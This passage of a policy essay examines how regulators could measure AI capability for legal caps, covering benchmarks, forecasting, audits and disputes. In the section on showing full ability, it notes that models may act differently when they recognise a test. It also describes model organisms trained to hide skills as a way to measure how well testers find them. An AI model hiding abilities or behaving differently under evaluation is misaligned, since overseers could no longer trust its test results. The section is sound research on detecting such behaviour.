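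The precision a cap needs depends on its design. An error of five months may be tolerable for a ceiling with several years of margin, but it is too large for a rule measured in weeks, such as Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The frontier gains only 2.3 to 3.5 points in that time. Comparing a new model directly with an old one would reduce the error.

### METR's template for a capability threshold

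METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies whose models are well behind the frontier, is a partial model for a cap. The company chooses several general benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions) and HumanEval (programming), and sets a maximum score for each, safely below the best results of early 2024. Its models must stay below every maximum.

The company also uses scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take a model over the threshold. Every three to six months, it gives its scores and forecasts to an outside auditor.

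When a model reaches the threshold, the company must run more intensive tests for dangerous abilities. Before a larger training run, it must also write a safety case and get an outside organization to approve it. A safety case is an argument that the next model won't pass a danger threshold without the necessary protections. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development.

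The template therefore combines a general threshold with a forecast, an outside check and real consequences. But METR leaves the maximum scores blank for the company to fill in, and the company runs the tests itself. The template also doesn't forbid models that cross the threshold.

Because one high score is enough to trigger the stricter measures, they apply to a model that is strong in only one area, even if its average score is low. This also causes more false alarms. If a model just under the threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding each of five maximum scores by luck, and these chances are independent, it has a 23% chance of exceeding at least one. That false alarm rate is acceptable when the result is closer testing, but a ban would be hard to defend.

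### Seven jobs and their possible owners

Researchers identified many of the gaps years ago. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists about a hundred research questions, including which properties of an AI system, if any, indicate risk reliably enough to base regulation on. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman of CAISI, lists some of the same questions. It asks how to combine the results of different evaluations and how well tests before release predict harm afterward. NIST also runs a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation.

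In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as an unusually action-oriented think tank that wants to make audits of AI companies possible. It plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become the auditor.

These groups have taken on parts of the research. Producing an official figure, year after year, that a company can challenge in court is a different commitment. Epoch AI, METR, the government institutes and the EU AI Office have not made it for any of these seven jobs:

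| Job | Closest existing work | What it lacks | Plausible owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a planned model independently of its developer | Developers' scaling laws; Epoch AI's trend forecasts | Outside access to the developer's experiments | Epoch AI or METR, using data that a regulator can demand |
| Keep a common scale with a legal definition and a stated error | Partly owned: Epoch AI's index, CAISI's scale | A fixed version, and rules for changing it | NIST |
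| Measure ability on work too long to time | Partly owned: METR's longest tasks, Epoch AI's office tasks | A unit of measurement | METR |
| Ensure that a test shows full ability | Partly owned: UK AISI, CAISI, METR | A known error rate for the testers | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Rate whole systems of many agents | UK AISI's tests with large token budgets | A standard definition of a system | UK AISI |
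| Link a score to a level of danger | Partly owned, for single dangers: UK AISI, RAND | A link to general capability | Government institutes, with security agencies |
| Settle disputed results | Partly owned: auditing standards, AVERI's proposals | Authority to order a retest and rule on it | A new public body |

### Linking a score to a danger

The hardest job is deciding which score is too high. An engineer can load steel beams until they break and then set a limit well below that point. Nobody can test AI models this way when failure would be a catastrophe, so researchers have to work backward from a particular harm to the skills it requires.

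They have got furthest in biology. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. Many of the tasks are no longer informative, but some still distinguish between models. Recent models have improved mostly on difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks. But a benchmark can't show that a model with these skills would help someone make a weapon. An uplift study would provide better evidence.

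Even a proven link would cover only biology. A regulator using a general scale would also have to know the general score at which models acquire the dangerous skill, and that score varies from model to model. Suppose it ranges from 150 to 162. A limit of 156 would allow some dangerous models and forbid some harmless ones. To exclude all the dangerous ones, the limit would have to be 150, or about 147 to allow for measurement error. More than 50 models on Epoch's September list score above 147.

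The link can also change after researchers establish it. A model that can break into most hospitals' networks is less dangerous once the hospitals have fixed their software, even though its score hasn't changed, so someone would have to repeat the research regularly.

METR's template contains an easier version of the job, in which companies publish "early warning thresholds", scores below which they are confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A company only has to find a point where it can still rule the danger out, not the point where danger begins. If a model can't carry out a simple laboratory procedure even with expert help, it probably can't guide an amateur through a harder one. Once a model passes the simple test, the regulator knows only that it can no longer rule the danger out, which is a good reason for more testing but weak grounds for a permanent ban.

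The institutes could do this research with security agencies, which know more about attackers' plans and resources. But they shouldn't set the limit alone. If researchers found that models above 160 raise the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 2%, a government would still have to decide whether to accept the added risk in return for the models' benefits.

### Showing a model's full ability

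Enforcing a cap requires an upper bound on what a model can do. Reuel and colleagues point out that tests of behavior give only a lower bound. Passing a test proves that a model can do something, but a model that fails may still be able to do it with a different prompt.

Ordinary choices about how to run a test already change scores a good deal. The Decoder reports that in an Epoch AI comparison, one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, depending on the settings. The effect was larger on programming benchmarks where the model works as an agent. For its own tests, Epoch AI uses each developer's default temperature (a setting for randomness) and gives the model no general instructions beforehand. This makes comparisons fairer, but it isn't meant to find the highest score a model could reach.

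Safeguards complicate the result further. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 sent about 8% of the tasks in one general index, most of them science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, counted the older model's answers as part of Fable 5's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores.

The choice can matter under a cap. Suppose Opus 4.8 solves half of the tasks handed over to it, and Fable 5 would have solved 80% of them without its safeguards. Those tasks add 4 percentage points to the overall score if testers count Opus's answers, 6.4 if they test Fable 5 without safeguards, and nothing if they count every handover as a failure. A regulator would normally want the score without safeguards, since someone who stole the model could remove them.

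Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which makes a low score still harder to trust.

To find out how often testers miss an ability, Reuel and colleagues suggest using model organisms, which are models deliberately built with a known property. A developer could train some models to hide a skill and ask an institute to find it without knowing which models have it. If the institute found the skill in all of 20 such models, it could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 14% of similar cases. That would give a regulator a stated error, which no elicitation method has today. But the result would apply only to abilities hidden in similar ways, and the method may not work for abilities that only the most capable models have.

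UK AISI and CAISI are the natural choices to run these trials because developers already give them some models with fewer safeguards. They would need to repeat the trials regularly, since a method that finds hidden abilities in this year's models may fail on next year's.

### Systems of many agents and very long work

Most proposed caps apply to a model, but a customer can run thousands of copies of it. Suppose one copy solves a hard problem 10% of the time, and a program can check the answer. If 50 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

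1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%

Without the checking program, someone would have to find the right answer among 50 attempts. If every copy fails for the same reason, 50 attempts are no better than one. The system's ability therefore depends on the number of copies, how different their mistakes are, and whether anything can check the work, and the model's own score measures none of these.

Groups of agents might also have abilities or pursue goals that no single agent has, and Reuel and colleagues describe evaluations of such groups as limited. UK AISI's experiments with larger token budgets are a start, but they show what one agent does with more compute. A rating for a whole system would have to specify the model, the software that coordinates the copies, the number of copies, the time allowed and the total compute. The rating would probably be a curve showing how ability grows with compute, and lawmakers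 would have to choose a point on it.

A limit on running compute, like Aguirre's example of 10^20 FLOP per second, wouldn't remove the need for such a rating. A model that uses 100 billion weights to produce each token, with about two operations per weight, needs about 10^13 FLOP per second to generate 50 tokens a second. The limit would allow roughly 10 million copies of it to run at once.

Large systems can also take on projects that are too long to time people on, which is already a problem for METR's time horizon. METR and Epoch AI partly avoid it by having people grade finished work, as in METR's open-ended tasks. Another option is to use unsolved problems. Solving one is impressive and sometimes easy to verify, but it doesn't convert into hours of human work, and evaluators learn very little from a failure when every human expert has failed too.

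Testers could instead compare AI systems only with each other, as people do with chess programs. Epoch AI notes that its index, like Elo ratings in chess, has no maximum. Harder tests could extend such a scale indefinitely. The scale would show that one system is well ahead of another, but legislators could no longer relate either system's score to human work.

### Forecasting one planned model

Epoch AI's trend predicts that a model setting a new record on January 1, 2027 would score about 170, with a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.4. The interval spans roughly 8.7 months of progress. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 fits the forecast for any date from September to early December, but this is a weak test because the interval is so wide. The forecast, like others by date, also isn't specific enough to decide whether one company's planned run may begin.

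An outside forecaster would need the developer's small-scale experiments to do that. Repeating them wouldn't cost much by the industry's standards. If the planned run takes 10^26 FLOP and the largest experiment takes a thousandth of that, 32 H100 chips could repeat the experiment in 90 days, while the full run would need about 32,000 chips for the same period. The developer's data and training methods would be much harder to obtain. The forecaster might have to work on the company's premises, as embedded evaluators do.

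METR's template gives the auditor only the company's own forecast. An independent forecaster would make its own prediction before training and publish its error afterward, perhaps without naming the model. It would also have to predict the gains from later training. Epoch AI has the forecasting experience and METR has better access, but neither can require companies to share the data. A forecaster needs many completed training runs to build a track record, so a government would have to start this work years before it relied on the results.

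### A scale that a law can cite

Epoch AI warns it may revisit the two anchors of its index as new models and benchmarks arrive. That is reasonable for research, but a law would have to refer to a frozen version that specifies the tests, the settings and how to calculate the error. When the tests became too easy, the scale's owner would have to run the old and new versions side by side for a while so that everyone could convert scores between them.

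Test questions can also contain mistakes. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI's June 2026 update to its hardest mathematics benchmark corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Under a cap, a company could ask the regulator to redo every past decision that depended on the faulty problems.

Other benchmarks have less obvious problems. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that roughly half of benchmarks test something abstract, such as "reasoning", without a clear and uncontested definition. Only about half justify the claim that they measure what they should, and a company's lawyers could use either finding to challenge a cap.

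The statistical methods that many AI scales borrow from exams also need work. An exam may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, while an AI benchmark has few models and far more questions. The models' abilities may also form clusters instead of the usual bell curve. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon et al., 2026) compared four estimation methods under 18,000 conditions, using simulated results based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

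This could be a problem for question-level scales like CAISI's, which used 35 models. CAISI has less to estimate because it chose a simple version of the method, with one number per question. The problem affects Epoch's index less directly, because Epoch fits average scores for whole benchmarks. But the small number of frontier models limits any scale near the top.

NIST is the most plausible organization to take on this work. It already maintains the United States' physical measurement standards, and its AI center, CAISI, has a working scale. NIST would need a legal mandate and long-term funding, and other countries would have to accept a unit maintained by the American government. An international agreement would probably need several national institutes to maintain the scale together.

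### Settling disputed results

When CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about V4 Pro, nobody had the authority to decide between them. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, so their disagreement probably comes mostly from the choice of tests, not from a faulty setup. A law could prevent this kind of dispute by naming the tests in advance.

Disputes could still arise over how someone ran the tests. Epoch AI makes its results easier to check by publishing code for several tests and a detailed log of each run. It also plans to link every result to the exact version of the code that produced it. A regulator using private questions couldn't publish all this, but it could show the logs to a court or a second laboratory.

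Anti-doping agencies divide an athlete's sample in two so that a laboratory can repeat the test. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a sealed copy of the exact checkpoint tested and a reserve of unused questions. A second institute could then test the same model without relying on the company or the first institute.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for overseeing AI auditors. It calls for a program to accredit them and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit companies listed in the United States. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Companies would get a formal chance to correct factual errors before an auditor published its conclusions.

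Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. The first is the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out that a company had deceived them about something important. A company near a cap would have a strong reason to hide a model, so a regulator would want the fourth level.

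BSI, Britain's national standards body, helped develop ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out the skills that AI auditors need. BSI says that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, and that AI developers provide many of these services. Competent auditors would make fewer mistakes, but neither this standard nor the proposed oversight body would determine whether a particular model had exceeded a limit. That would require a tribunal with technical staff and the power to order a retest. It would have to rule quickly, because the frontier would gain 7 points during a six-month case.

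### Whether a low compute limit makes precision unnecessary

Some advocates of strict limits would make most of these jobs unnecessary by setting a compute ceiling far below anything dangerous. An error of 3 points on a capability scale wouldn't matter then, because no permitted model would come near the danger level. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, take roughly this position in their draft treaty, which sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

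Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, a hundred times the ceiling. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed would fall to the ceiling in about 31 months. Their separate estimates for three families of models give 18 to 40 months.

Small models are already catching up. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scores 145.0 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 144.6 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set the record in March 2025. The Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, so a developer could train a model of this size on about 55 trillion tokens before reaching the treaty's ceiling. That is a very large amount of text, so a model about as capable as the best of early 2025 may now fit under the ceiling.

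The comparison may make the Qwen model look better than it is. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. The model may also have learned from the answers of larger models, in which case Aguirre's accounting rules would count the larger models' compute as well. Even with these corrections, the trend is clear. The treaty's restrictions on algorithm research are meant to slow it, and its ban on large experiments would help.

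The conservative view is right that a regulator with a 31-month margin doesn't need to know a model's capability to within a few weeks. But the regulator does need to know whether the margin will last 18 months or 40, which requires someone to keep measuring how capable the permitted models are. The regulator would also have to rate systems made of many copies of those models.

A low ceiling also forbids many harmless models, including some that people already use. A government that considers this too restrictive will set the limit closer to the dangerous level, where an error of a few months could use up most of the remaining margin. A low ceiling does not help with Amodei's waiting period, because its trigger is the difference between a new model and the previous one.
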